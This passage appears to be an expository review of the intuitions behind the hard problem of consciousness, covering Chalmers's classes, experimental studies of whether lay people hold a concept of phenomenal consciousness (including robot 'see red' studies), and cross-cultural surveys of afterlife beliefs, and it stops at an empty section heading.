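# The separate intuitions behind the hard problem of consciousness

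## What are hard-problem intuitions, and why separate them?

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. Philosophers call a mental state phenomenally conscious if there is "something it is like" to be in it, as there is when someone has a toothache or looks at a bright red square. By contrast, a person who believes that Paris is in France still believes it while thinking about other things, but holding the belief feels like nothing. Most people would say that other humans are conscious in this sense, that cats and bats may well be, and that trees and rocks are not.

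The hard problem of consciousness is to explain how something physical, such as activity in a brain, gives rise to experience, and why it does so at all. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts it with the "easy" problems of explaining how a brain learns, remembers, integrates what it perceives or produces a verbal report. Researchers haven't solved the easy problems either, but they know that solving one means finding the neural or computational mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is different, he argues, because finding the mechanism for every function would still leave unexplained why the processing comes with any experience.

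Realism is the view that phenomenal consciousness exists, and illusionism is the view that it only seems to. A realist can also think that consciousness is wholly physical, and Papineau (2019) points out in *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’* that most contemporary philosophers of mind hold both views. They accept that people have experiences and reject only the intuition that experiences are something over and above the brain.

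Both camps can work on what Chalmers calls the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. The data are things people say, such as "It is hard to see how consciousness could be physical". In *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Sękowski and Rorot (2021) quote remarks that one of them heard from non-philosophers in conversation, including "this is what the brain does, but how do I experience X?" Since talking is behaviour, the meta-problem is strictly speaking one of the easy problems. Chalmers requires a solution to be topic-neutral, meaning that it does not itself mention consciousness. "People find consciousness puzzling because they notice how puzzling it is" fails this requirement, because anyone who offered it would still have to explain consciousness.

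Chalmers uses the term "problem intuition" for a disposition to judge or report that consciousness poses a special problem, and also for the judgments and reports themselves. The term includes conclusions that a person reaches by philosophical argument, though he is mainly interested in judgments that people make before any argument. In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, he again defines problem intuitions as dispositions to make "certain key judgments". These judgments differ a good deal from one another.

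### Chalmers's classes

Chalmers sorts the central problem intuitions into four classes.

| Class | Subject of the judgment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | How hard consciousness is to explain | There is a gap between physical processes and experience; explaining behaviour does not explain consciousness |
| Metaphysical | What consciousness is | It is non-physical; it is fundamental or simple |
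| Knowledge | How anyone knows about consciousness | Mary, a scientist raised in a black-and-white room, learns something on first seeing red; it is hard to know what it is like to be a bat |
| Modal | What is possible or conceivable | A physical duplicate of a person might lack consciousness (a "zombie"); one person might experience red where another experiences green |

He also lists some related intuitions, including that consciousness has special value. Others are about which things are conscious (many people feel that robots are not), about the self, and about the qualities that experience presents and how directly it presents them. He does not claim the list is complete.

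He treats the explanatory and metaphysical classes as the most central. Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma, in *Zombie Intuitions*, instead call conceivability judgments, especially those about zombies, the most fundamental. The ranking affects what follows from evidence that few people can conceive of a zombie, or that they do so only because of a trick of wording. Such evidence weakens the whole problem if the problem rests on zombies, but leaves most of the puzzlement untouched if the explanatory intuitions are the core.

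In a footnote, Chalmers also predicts that knowledge intuitions will be somewhat more widespread than conceivability intuitions, and explanatory intuitions somewhat more widespread than metaphysical ones. He guesses that intuitions about Mary and about colour inversion ("your green could be my red") will prove particularly robust. Inversion is a modal intuition, so he evidently does not expect all modal intuitions to be rare. He warns that much will depend on how researchers phrase the claims, and that conceivability may be the hardest to phrase well. When he wrote, he knew of no experiments on either zombies or Mary. These predictions can be true only if some people have one kind of intuition without another.

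### Five components

A person who says that consciousness is puzzling may have in mind one or more of at least five intuitions, which fit the four classes unevenly.

The gap intuition is that physical facts, however complete, leave experience unexplained. It belongs to the explanatory class. Zombie conceivability is the judgment that one can coherently conceive of a physical duplicate of a person who has no experience. It belongs to the modal class, but it does not commit anyone to thinking that zombies are possible. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 36% judged zombies conceivable but not metaphysically possible.

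Survival dualism is the intuition that some or all of the mind can continue without the body, especially after death. It resembles the metaphysical intuition that consciousness is non-physical, and psychologists often study it under the name "intuitive dualism". Chalmers observes that this research mostly concerns the self, such as whether a self could move into another body or outlive its own. Questions about experience are separate, because someone can expect a dead parent's character and memories to live on without having an opinion about whether pain is a brain process. It is also possible to be sure that pain is more than a brain process and equally sure that it stops for good when the brain does.

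The two remaining components, ineffability and intrinsicness, are not among his classes. The ineffability intuition is that words cannot convey the quality of an experience. The most similar intuition in the table is the one about Mary, but that concerns what physical information leaves out. Two people who have both seen red all their lives may still feel that neither can put the experience into words. The intrinsicness intuition is that an experience has its quality in itself, apart from its causes, effects and relations. On this view, a pain would hurt just as it does even if it had no cause and no effects.

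Chalmers does mention both, as properties that consciousness may only seem to have. He denies that the hard problem depends on either, because even if consciousness is not intrinsic, one can still ask why there is anything it is like to be a creature with a brain, and that question is just as hard. Papineau finds this baffling. He argues that if the hard problem is a matter of what people find puzzling, then it depends precisely on their belief that consciousness is intrinsic, non-physical and so on, and a materialist can answer it by saying that they are mistaken.

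Chalmers and Papineau are partly answering different questions. Chalmers asks what a person must assume to state the problem, and he seems right that they need only assume that experience exists. Papineau asks what makes people feel the problem, which analysis can't settle. To answer it, a researcher would have to find people to whom experience does not seem intrinsic and see whether they are less puzzled.

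### Measuring the components apart

Psychologists have often combined several of these intuitions into one measure. Forstmann and Burgmer review these questionnaires in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*. One of them, a fourteen-item "dualism" scale from 2013, treated belief in a lasting soul, denial that the mind reduces to the brain, and even belief in free will as expressions of a single attitude. A churchgoer who expects neuroscience to explain pain and an atheist who thinks it never will could get similar scores on such a scale.

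They tested their own 24-item questionnaire on 1,074 people across four studies. Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, yielded eight distinct beliefs about mind and matter. Two of the most popular were interactionism, the view that mind and body are distinct substances that affect each other, and non-reductive physicalism, the view that the mind depends on physical processes but cannot be reduced to them. Philosophers regard these as rivals, so a single scale from dualist to physicalist is a poor way to describe a population that favors both. The result supports measuring beliefs about the mind separately, but it does not confirm the division into five components, because the eight beliefs are philosophical positions that do not match those components.

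To be tested separately, a component needs its own content, a task that elicits it, a measurable distribution, and a proposed cause that predicts when it will appear.

The content of an intuition is easy to get wrong. Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, gives an example from zombie research. Let P be a full physical description of a person and Q the claim that the person is conscious. Zombie conceivability is the judgment that "P and not Q" is conceivable. A researcher who asks "Would a duplicate of you be conscious?" is instead asking whether Q is false if P is true. Chalmers, a leading defender of the zombie argument, would answer that of course the duplicate would be conscious, so he would count as lacking the intuition if a study used this question as its test.

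Even when an intuition's content is specified, people may be unable to answer a direct question about it. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"*, a preliminary study showed that lay participants could not competently answer direct questions about conceivability. Fischer and Sytsma therefore gave people a short description to imagine and asked what was true in the imagined situation. Other components are easier to ask about. In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz separated an explanatory intuition from a metaphysical one by having participants rate the statements that activity in a certain brain region fully explains the properties of pain and that the feeling of pain just is that activity. Participants also rated matching statements about water and H2O, a baseline case that puzzles hardly anyone. Separate questions can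 reveal a difference between the two intuitions, but in his first study the two statements about pain drew nearly equal agreement.

Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2026) warn in *Direct or Indirect Realism?* that an agreement rating need not reflect a belief the participant already held, especially when the participant has never considered the question. Most people have never considered most questions about consciousness, and researchers still dispute whether ordinary people even have the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

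Distribution means how many people have the intuition, and which people. Chalmers assumes that problem intuitions are widely shared, or at least have a widely shared basis, but says that evidence could overturn this assumption. He grants that, for each intuition, some people reject it on reflection. *Explaining variation within the meta-problem* gives this variation more weight, treating it as a serious constraint on any solution to the meta-problem. For example, a theory on which every human brain produces the gap intuition has to explain why some people report no gap.

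The last requirement, a candidate cause, makes the separation useful. One old suggestion is that fear of death makes people dualists. If this fear produces survival dualism, that intuition should grow stronger when people think about dying, but there is no obvious reason for the taste of coffee to become harder to describe. A proposed cause that predicted the same rise in all five components would give no reason to treat them as separate.

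Evidence that two intuitions are distinct comes mainly from dissociations, which are cases where one intuition is present or changes while the other is absent or stays the same. For example, a woman might lose her belief in heaven (survival dualism) but still find it just as impossible to tell a friend what coffee tastes like (the ineffability intuition).

Correlations are weaker evidence in either direction. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a survey in which participants answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion, including whether each consists of something physical. People with a stronger belief in an immortal soul tended to give less physicalist answers about consciousness. Belief in a soul may shape the judgment about consciousness, the judgment may shape the belief, or religious upbringing may contribute to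 both. Choosing among these explanations requires measuring the belief and the judgment separately.

Papineau would expect such correlations, because he suspects that the whole feeling of puzzlement comes from one brute intuition, that the mind is distinct from the brain. He notes that the usual wording of the hard problem already assumes this distinction. Fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O does not "give rise to" water, because it is water. So anyone who wonders how the brain gives rise to experience is already thinking of them as two things. His proposal is a reason to look for dissociations, because it makes the risky prediction that people who lack the intuition of distinctness should not feel an explanatory gap.

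### Immediate intuitions and considered judgments

Finding people who lack an intuition is harder than finding people who deny it. In the survey of philosophers, 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% endorsed non-physicalism, but these are considered judgments rather than intuitions. Chalmers says a person may feel inclined towards dualism but reject it because the reasons for physicalism outweigh the inclination. He adds that it is not obvious that such an inclination is always there.

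Research on other subjects shows that an idea can persist after it has been outweighed. Fischer and colleagues review experiments in which adults with scientific training judged as fast as they could whether statements about the natural world were true. They were more likely to accept a false statement when it fitted the naïve theory of the subject, and they took longer to judge a true statement correctly when it clashed with that theory. The usual interpretation is that the naïve theory stays in memory and people have to suppress it each time. In similar tests, Alzheimer's patients reverted to the answers of pre-school children. People also give a supernatural account of death in a religious context and a biological one in a secular context, so a single questionnaire may record only one of them. Applying any of this to the gap intuition or to zombies is a guess, because the speeded experiments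 came from the natural and life sciences.

Sękowski and Rorot object that Chalmers never says clearly enough what an intuition is. If intuitions are merely dispositions to believe, then "consciousness is non-physical" has no better standing than "the Earth is flat", and the debate already favors the illusionist. If they have more authority than that, it already favors the realist. The objection matters to anyone who wants to use the intuitions to learn the truth about consciousness, but much less to research on who has which intuition and why, because a survey can record what people believe without determining whether they are right.

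Appealing to suppressed intuitions also risks making the claim that everyone has the intuition impossible to test, since any denial could be counted as suppression. Anyone who says that a denier secretly feels the gap should be able to point to some sign of it, such as hesitation or more slips under time pressure. If someone says immediately, and in every setting, that pain is just brain activity, that is fair evidence that not everyone has the intuition.

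## Do ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness?

People can't have an intuition about something they have no concept of. Someone who doesn't know what a prime number is can't find it obvious that there are infinitely many, and someone without the concept of phenomenal consciousness can't find it puzzling that brains produce it. So for four of the five intuitions, it makes sense to ask whether people have the concept before asking how many have the intuition. The exception is survival dualism, which need not involve experience.

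Philosophers have mostly thought the answer is yes, and too obvious to check. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, quotes several of them, including Philip Goff, who holds that phenomenal consciousness is "part of our common-sense picture of the world". Wyrwa calls this the obviousness claim. A tacit grasp of the concept would be enough for the claim to hold, even if lay people don't know the philosophers' vocabulary. Experiments can test the claim because it is about what people notice.

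### Asking without a word

Researchers can't simply ask people about phenomenal consciousness, because everyday English has no word for it. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, calls this the problem of a missing folk term. When people say that a boxer was knocked unconscious, they mean that he was no longer awake and responsive. In a database of conversations between children and their caregivers, Reuter found only one use of such words by a child, a nine-year-old reading a story in which a dog checks whether a sick rabbit is still conscious. The children used "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times.

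The lack of a word is weak evidence that people lack the concept. Reuter also counted words in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains about a billion words, and found that general terms tend to be rarer than specific ones. "Dog" occurs 98,847 times and "living being" only 354, yet Americans can tell living things from lifeless ones.

Researchers ask about particular states, such as pain or hunger, and check whether the answers are correlated. If people who deny one kind of experience to a creature usually deny it the others, they are probably using a single category. Gray, Gray and Wegner used this approach in 2007 with over 1,200 participants, who answered questions such as whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. Reuter reports that the entities participants thought capable of hunger and fear were also those they thought capable of pain and pleasure.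 Thinking, planning and memory formed a second group. This resembles philosophers' division between states that feel like something and states that are about something, but the study did not ask about seeing colors.

In 2008 Knobe and Prinz got a similar result with companies. Participants rated "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" as natural (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" as weird (2.8). Knobe and Prinz inferred that ordinary people think a company can have mental states but not experiences, and that people must therefore have the concept of experience.

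Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, objected that a joyful company may sound odd only because a company can't smile or laugh. To show that people have the concept, they argued, a researcher must find that people ascribe experiences to some agents and not others, and that the difference doesn't just reflect how the agents behave. They had students rate sentences about behavior and found a comparable contrast. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" scored 6.7, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. People can know that companies don't eat burritos without having a concept of experience. The original sentences were also unbalanced, since the ones with "feeling" did not mention what the feeling was about. According to Wyrwa, the contrast disappeared when later researchers corrected the design.

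### The robot that sees red

The best-known study, Sytsma and Machery's *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009; in print 2010), questioned philosophers and people with little or no training in philosophy or consciousness studies. Participants read about either a man or a small robot that did not look human. In one version, the agent picked out a red box from red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door, as the task required. In the other, the red box gave the agent an electric shock, and the agent did not try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did [the agent] see red?" or "Did [the agent] feel pain?" on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

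Wyrwa's review gives the mean answers, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread) in parentheses.

| Question | Lay people | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the human see red? | 5.98 (1.25) | 5.90 (1.46) |
| Did the human feel pain? | 6.15 (1.01) | 6.44 (0.87) |
| Did the robot see red? | 5.15 (1.85) | 3.48 (1.94) |
| Did the robot feel pain? | 2.54 (1.99) | 2.02 (1.53) |

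Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as textbook examples of phenomenal states. Sytsma and Machery reasoned that anyone who puts the two in one category, and thinks a simple robot has no experiences, should deny that the robot has either. On average, the philosophers in their study did so, while lay people accepted that the robot saw red but denied that it felt pain. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, a later account of the study, concludes that the result casts doubt on the idea that first-person experience makes phenomenal states obvious.

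The two groups do differ, but by less than it sounds. The philosophers' mean for "saw red" was only half a point below "not sure", and the answers were so spread out that some philosophers must have leaned towards yes. Like lay people, they rated the robot higher for seeing red than for feeling pain, though the gap was about 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 for lay people. If treating the two states alike is the test for having the concept, the philosophers only roughly passed it.

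The finding about lay people seems solid. In a follow-up, Sytsma and Machery encouraged participants to think harder and got the same answers. A project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, including this one, again found lay people more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Researchers disagree mainly about what the result means.

### What does "seeing red" mean?

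People say that a supermarket scanner "sees" a barcode without implying that it has an inner life. "See red" can likewise be read functionally, as detecting red things and responding to them, or phenomenally, as having the experience of red. Several critics argued that lay participants read the question about the robot functionally, while philosophers read it phenomenally. If so, a lay person could have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, think the robot isn't phenomenally conscious, and still answer truthfully that it sees red. Chalmers points out that he described this ambiguity in 1996, and that he also noted then that "pain" suggests the phenomenal reading more strongly than "see" does.

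Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested the objection by giving participants alternatives to saying that the robot "saw" something, such as that it "identified" or "located" something. Participants tended to prefer these alternatives. But some of the options named an object ("located the green box") while others did not ("saw green"), and they always appeared in the same order. When Sytsma repeated the study with these problems fixed, participants were willing to say both that the robot detected colors and that it saw them. He counts this against the objection, but it is weak evidence, because people who use "saw" to mean roughly "detected" would also say both.

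A better test is to change the verb in the question. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the robot study across cultures and added four conditions asking whether the human or the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". Critics had expected "experience" to bring out the phenomenal reading if any word could, but lay people still tended to say that the robot experienced red and to deny that it experienced pain. Sytsma and Ozdemir concluded that problem intuitions are not widespread, since a person who doesn't recognize experiences as phenomenal can't be puzzled by their phenomenal character. If so, the meta-problem would be a question about philosophers. Ozdemir (2022), in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, and Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, later found similar results with different entities.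 Their participants said that various physical and robotic duplicates of a person could see colors, and gave similar answers about experiencing sights and sounds.

Chalmers admitted that the result surprised him and that "experience red" and "see red" are "less different than I thought". But he argued that most words in this area have several meanings, and that people can have a concept even if no word expresses it unambiguously. That is true, but it makes the ambiguity objection harder to test. If even "experience" can have a functional reading, the critics need to say which wording would bring out the phenomenal one. Otherwise they could explain away any answer about a robot.

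Researchers can explain to participants which sense of "experience" they mean. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, told participants that people are "experiencers" with an inner life, whereas thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines are not. Their answers suggested that lay people notice the phenomenal side of experience. Sytsma objected that this measures how people use a concept they have just learned. He is right that it can't show they had the concept before, though a concept that people can pick up from one paragraph is probably close to how they already think. Peressini also found that lay people think of the felt qualities of experience as physical. If so, people can have a concept of these qualities without thinking that a physical account would leave anything out.

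### Where people put the pain

Sytsma and Machery first explained the lay answers by valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. People might accept that a robot sees red, which is neutral, but deny that it feels pain, which is unpleasant, because they doubt that a robot can mind anything. Later results led Sytsma to drop this explanation. He now thinks that most people treat redness as a quality of the tomato and pain as a quality of the ankle, rather than as qualities of mental states. They would then accept that a robot with a camera can detect the red on a box, but deny that it can feel pain, because it has no flesh to hurt. On this view, the ambiguity objection fails because lay people have no phenomenal reading of "see red" to overlook.

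The evidence is better for pain than for color, where studies of lay opinion conflict. Reuter and Sytsma described badly injured soldiers who say they feel no pain until the fighting is over. Of the participants, 70.2% chose the statement that an injured soldier "has pain but does not feel it", although most philosophers would say that an unfelt pain is not a pain. In another study, 65% agreed that a woman who suddenly seems to feel a pain in her ankle might be hallucinating it. Other researchers have found that such answers depend heavily on context, and some argue that "pain" has more than one meaning.

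These answers do not show that people lack a concept of felt pain, because anyone who says that a soldier has a pain he doesn't feel has to distinguish the pain from the feeling of it. Most participants seem to reject the philosophers' view that the two are the same. Reuter concludes, more modestly than Sytsma, that people distinguish pains from feelings of pain but probably think about phenomenal consciousness much less often than philosophers have assumed.

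### The word "experience" outside philosophy

Another way to look for the concept is to study how people use words outside experiments. Eric Schwitzgebel maintains that "experience" often refers to phenomenal consciousness in normal English. Sytsma and Fischer checked this claim in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical* (2023). They drew random samples of 100 uses of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from each of three sources: the non-academic sections of the American corpus, its academic section, and articles since 1990 in ten leading philosophy journals. They each sorted the uses by meaning independently and agreed on the main category 93% of the time.

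The table gives the share of uses that referred to a mental state or episode of any kind.

| Source | "experience" | "experiences" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Academic | 13% | 5.2% |
| Philosophy journals | 35% | 75.3% |
| Philosophy of mind articles only | 65.5% | 86.0% |

In ordinary English, "experience" mostly means knowledge or skill and where it comes from ("work a couple years to get experience"), or an event someone goes through ("Curtis wanted a small-school experience"). Of the 195 non-academic uses that Sytsma and Fischer could classify, only five used the word in a mental sense, and even those came from near-academic settings, such as a quotation from a psychoanalyst and a discussion of a philosopher's work on near-death experiences. Sytsma and Fischer also looked for a substitute among the words closest in meaning to "experience" in two philosophy encyclopedias.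 The only familiar candidates were "perception", "awareness" and "sensation", and the first two ordinarily concern what someone knows or thinks.

The study counts against Schwitzgebel's claim, but it is much less informative about whether people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers who don't work on the mind presumably have it, yet only 23.5% of their uses of "experience" were mental. A few of the ordinary uses are also debatable. One writer remarks that caffeine and nicotine affect dopamine, so it is "not surprising you experience more energy". Sytsma and Fischer see no obvious phenomenal meaning in this, but a reader could easily take it to describe how coffee and cigarettes make people feel.

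Sytsma and Fischer also argue, more boldly, that if people have no word for phenomenal consciousness, the realists' own reasoning gives cause to doubt that it exists. Realists often say that phenomenal consciousness is such an obvious part of mental life that people are bound to have a concept of it and a word for it. But a realist can simply give up the assumption about words. It was never very plausible, since gravity, for example, affected people before they had a word for it.

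Owesen (2021), in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that philosophers use the related phrase "what it's like" in a technical sense. So when a lay person talks about what it's like to have twins, this is no evidence that they believe in phenomenal consciousness either.

### How far the evidence goes

If lay people have a single category of experience and apply it readily, their judgments about pain, color, sound and hunger should vary together once researchers control for behavior and wording. If Sytsma is right, the judgments should instead depend on something else, such as where people think the color or pain is located. Chalmers thinks that many or most people have concepts of specific experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing a color, but he is neutral on whether they also have a concept that unites them. On his view, the judgments may not vary together, but each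 specific concept can still make people feel that something is puzzling.

The robot studies count against the first possibility but don't rule it out, because people who have the concept could still attribute some experiences to a robot and not others. People born unable to feel pain still see colors, and a lay participant might think a simple robot is similar. We should expect people with the concept to deny that the robot has either state only if they also believe it has no experiences at all. Philosophers tend to believe this about simple robots, but the concept doesn't require it.

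The studies don't settle the disagreement between Sytsma and Chalmers, because the researchers never asked participants whether they find pain or color puzzling. Wyrwa objects more broadly to how the studies test for the concept. Ned Block and Chalmers introduced phenomenal consciousness to a wide readership in the 1990s with long lists of examples from all the senses and beyond. Experimenters have reduced those lists to a few test questions without showing that the answers indicate whether someone has the concept. He concludes that the studies show how people ascribe mental states, but not whether they have the concept. Owesen similarly finds no compelling evidence that ordinary people believe in phenomenal consciousness. Ozdemir instead argues that the evidence shows the intuitions are rare, which raises what he calls the reverse meta-problem of why anyone should believe in phenomenal consciousness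 if so few people find it intuitive. The evidence supports Wyrwa and Owesen better than Ozdemir, but it does undermine the claim that everyone finds the concept obvious, since people so rarely use it where philosophers expected them to.

Recent surveys don't settle whether ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. *Lay perspectives on the physical and non-physical nature of consciousness* reports that both physicalist and non-physicalist attitudes to consciousness are common, so people are clearly willing to take a position when asked. But they may take "consciousness" to mean being awake, or the mind in general, unless the question rules this out.

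The results fit together fairly well if ordinary people have a category of feelings that is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. Participants grouped hunger, fear, pain and pleasure together in the 2007 study, and participants also said the robot could see but not feel pain. Reuter considers "feeling" the most promising everyday term for phenomenal consciousness, but notes that it doesn't normally apply to seeing or hearing. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that no word in any known language covers both what one sees and what one feels. No study has directly tested the idea of a narrower category, so it is only a reasonable guess.

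### Which intuitions need which concept

The intuition that zombies are conceivable depends most on having a single concept that covers all experience, because a zombie lacks every kind of experience at once. A person could start to imagine one by listing experiences it lacks, such as pain, color and the taste of coffee, but they would need an idea of what these have in common to know how to continue the list. A duplicate that never feels pain is easier to imagine and requires only the concept of felt pain, but it is not a zombie.

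The gap intuition has a general and a specific version. People need a general concept of phenomenal consciousness to wonder why there is any experience in the universe, but not to wonder why activity in a certain brain region should hurt. Díaz could therefore study the intuition by asking only about pain. Similarly, Chalmers points out that people need only the concept of how colors look to wonder whether someone else's green looks like their own red. He thinks the most common problem intuitions are of this specific kind. If so, Sytsma and Ozdemir could be right that most people lack the general concept but wrong that problem intuitions are rare.

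The ineffability intuition requires even less. Someone who can't describe the taste of coffee needs only an idea of that taste, and may well think of it as a property of the coffee. The intrinsicness intuition can also be about a single experience, but it requires the idea of a felt quality. A person who thinks a pain is simply something wrong with the ankle may agree that the pain has its character "in itself" and mean only something about the ankle.

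Survival dualism doesn't require the general concept of experience or any specific one. A person can expect the dead to know things, want things and watch over their children without ever having wondered whether there is something it is like to be dead.

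## Do people everywhere expect the mind to survive death?

Psychologists usually study survival dualism by telling people about a death and asking which of the dead person's capacities still work. In *What happens after death*, a study of the Vezo people of Madagascar, the questions include whether a dead man's eyes work, whether he can hear people's voices and whether he remembers where his house is. People may have a stock answer about heaven or the ancestors, but they probably don't have one about whether a dead man remembers his house, so they have to work it out. Their answers should therefore show how they reason about death rather than which doctrine they know.

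Early studies of this kind had between 46 and 260 adult participants. For *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues questioned 10,195 adults in 24 countries. Participants read about Bill and his grandmother, who walked in the park together every week until she fell ill and died in hospital. In one version a doctor tells Bill that his grandmother is dead, and in the other a priest, or another religious authority suited to the country, tells him that she is with God. Each participant read one version and answered six yes-or-no questions about states the researchers had classed as mental or bodily.

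| Question about the grandmother | Class | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does she still love Bill? | Mental | 59% |
| Does she still know what his favorite food is? | Mental | 42% |
| Does she still want to talk to him? | Mental | 42% |
| Can she still hear his voice? | Bodily | 33% |
| Does she still have a functioning brain? | Bodily | 11% |
| Can she still be hungry? | Bodily | 5% |

### More mind than body, but not much of either

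When asked what continues after death, participants said yes to 47.4% of the mental questions and 16.1% of the bodily ones, and the mental figure was higher in every country. A gap like this is the usual evidence for intuitive dualism. But participants said yes to only 31.8% of the questions overall. The most common number of yes answers per person was zero, both in the whole sample and in 19 of the 24 countries (all except China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore).

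These results are compatible, because the comparison doesn't reflect how low both figures are. Someone who says that the grandmother still loves Bill, but that the other five capacities they were asked about have stopped, counts as favoring the mind over the body.

Barrett and colleagues had found the same combination in 2021 in six populations, including the Shuar of Ecuador and residents of Storozhnitsa in Ukraine. Overall, participants judged psychological traits more likely than bodily ones to continue after death, but in every population most people gave mostly non-dualist answers. They concluded that people can think like dualists, but that their default is "intuitive materialism", the judgment that mental states end when the body dies.

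Shtulman (2022), in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, writes that the Shuar and the Ukrainian villagers in the study did not reliably distinguish psychological traits from bodily ones, whereas Hoogeveen and colleagues write that the study's three small-scale societies showed the same pattern as their own sample. The disagreement is fairly minor, because people who answer no to most questions can show only a small difference between the two kinds of trait.

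In an earlier abstract, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2023) agreed that "intuitive materialism is the cross-cultural norm". In the later version they say only that materialist beliefs and beliefs in mental continuity are both widespread, which fits their figures better. Zero was the most common score, given by 39% of participants, but the other 61% thought that at least one capacity continued. In 20 of the 24 countries, a majority said that the grandmother still loves Bill, with the share ranging from 28% in Turkey to 82% in China and Singapore. So most people don't expect everything to stop, but the expectation that the mind carries on is not universal.

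### What a "yes" is worth

The answers about love may also be weaker evidence than they appear that people expect the mind to survive. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that participants may have been playing along with the story, or may have found it cold to say that a grandmother no longer loves her grandson. "She still loves him" can mean just that the bond matters. The researchers suggest also asking about anger and jealousy, or about a love of Netflix. If participants say that the grandmother keeps her affection but not her bad temper, they are probably idealizing her rather than reasoning about minds.

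A "no" can mislead too. In *Does the Body Survive Death?* (2016), Watson-Jones, Busch and colleagues asked participants whether a dead man misses his children. Many said no, but when asked why, some explained that he knows he will see them soon. These participants believed the man could still think, yet a yes-or-no form would record only that one of his capacities had ended. Such cases may be uncommon, since people's explanations nearly always matched their yes-or-no answers in earlier research by the psychologist Jesse Bering.

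Defenders of intuitive dualism can reply that many people start out as dualists and learn to deny it. If so, some people who reject an afterlife should still say that one of Bill's grandmother's mental capacities continues after her death. In a small 2002 study, Bering found that more than half of those who denied an afterlife said that emotions or knowledge continue. In the larger study, only 16.9% of atheists who denied an afterlife said that at least one state continues.

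Hoogeveen and colleagues also compared two kinds of inconsistency across the whole sample. While 19.4% of participants believed in an afterlife but said that none of the grandmother's states continue, only 5.8% rejected an afterlife but said that something does. The researchers consider this a problem for intuitive dualism, which implies that the intuition should be more widespread than the doctrine. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because believers outnumbered deniers by about three to one. About 26% of believers said that nothing continues and about 23% of deniers said that something does, so the inconsistencies are almost equally common within each group. The researchers also counted anyone who chose more than the lowest point on a seven-point scale as a believer. Still, about three quarters of deniers said that nothing continues, which is hard to explain if dualism is everyone's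 default.

National surveys of explicit belief show a different pattern across countries. *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries* (Chen, Cowden and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nationally representative samples totaling 202,898 people. In Indonesia, 95% said they believe in life after death, the highest share of any country. Japan had the lowest, 21%, with another 47% unsure. Yet in the grandmother study, 75% of Japanese participants said that she still loves Bill. In India, 57% answered "yes" or "unsure" in the survey, the lowest combined share of any country, but Indian participants had one of the highest rates of "yes" answers about the grandmother.

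Some of this contrast may come from who took part, since the grandmother study recruited its Japanese and Indian participants through online panels. But the questions also differ. Chen and colleagues note that many Japanese people practice ancestor worship and other rituals as part of daily life rather than organized religion. Someone who greets a dead grandparent at a household shrine may hesitate over a survey question about "life after death" but readily say that the grandparent still cares.

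### A different story, a different answer

The religious version of the grandmother story raised the chance of a yes by about ten percentage points. In a smaller study, the story had a much larger effect. Watson-Jones and colleagues interviewed or surveyed 114 people in Austin, Texas, and 114 on the Pacific island of Tanna, in Vanuatu. The youngest were seven years old. Everyone heard about the death of a man called David. In one story he has a stroke, and the hospital gives him four injections but can't save him. In the other his family holds a good funeral for him, and he is now with God.

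Participants then answered seven questions about biological processes, such as whether David's heart beats, and seven about psychological ones, such as whether he knows his wife's name. The table gives the average number of processes, out of seven, that participants said still work.

| Story and place | Biological | Psychological |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, Tanna | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| Hospital, Austin | 0.74 | 1.78 |
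| With God, Tanna | 4.03 | 2.98 |
| With God, Austin | 2.40 | 3.81 |

After the hospital story, people in both places said that nearly everything stops at death. They were still more likely to say that psychological processes continue than biological ones, but on Tanna they said this of about one in seven psychological processes on average. After the religious story, people said that far more processes continue, and on Tanna they were more likely to say this of biological processes than psychological ones.

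The researchers had expected the islanders to say that the body continues after death as well as the mind, because 98% of their Tanna sample were Presbyterian and people there often read scripture literally. Many Christian churches teach that God will raise the bodies of the dead. One islander explained that David's legs work because God gives them power, and another, when asked about hunger, said that there is plenty of food in heaven. These islanders expect David to survive death, but they don't seem to expect his mind to survive without a body, so their answers aren't evidence of survival dualism.

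In *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors*, Astuti and Harris (2008) studied people in rural Madagascar who live with strong obligations to their ancestors. From the age of eight, participants said that death ends most bodily and mental processes, but they said more of these processes continue when the story they heard was about ancestral practices than when it was about a corpse.

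### Bloom's two systems

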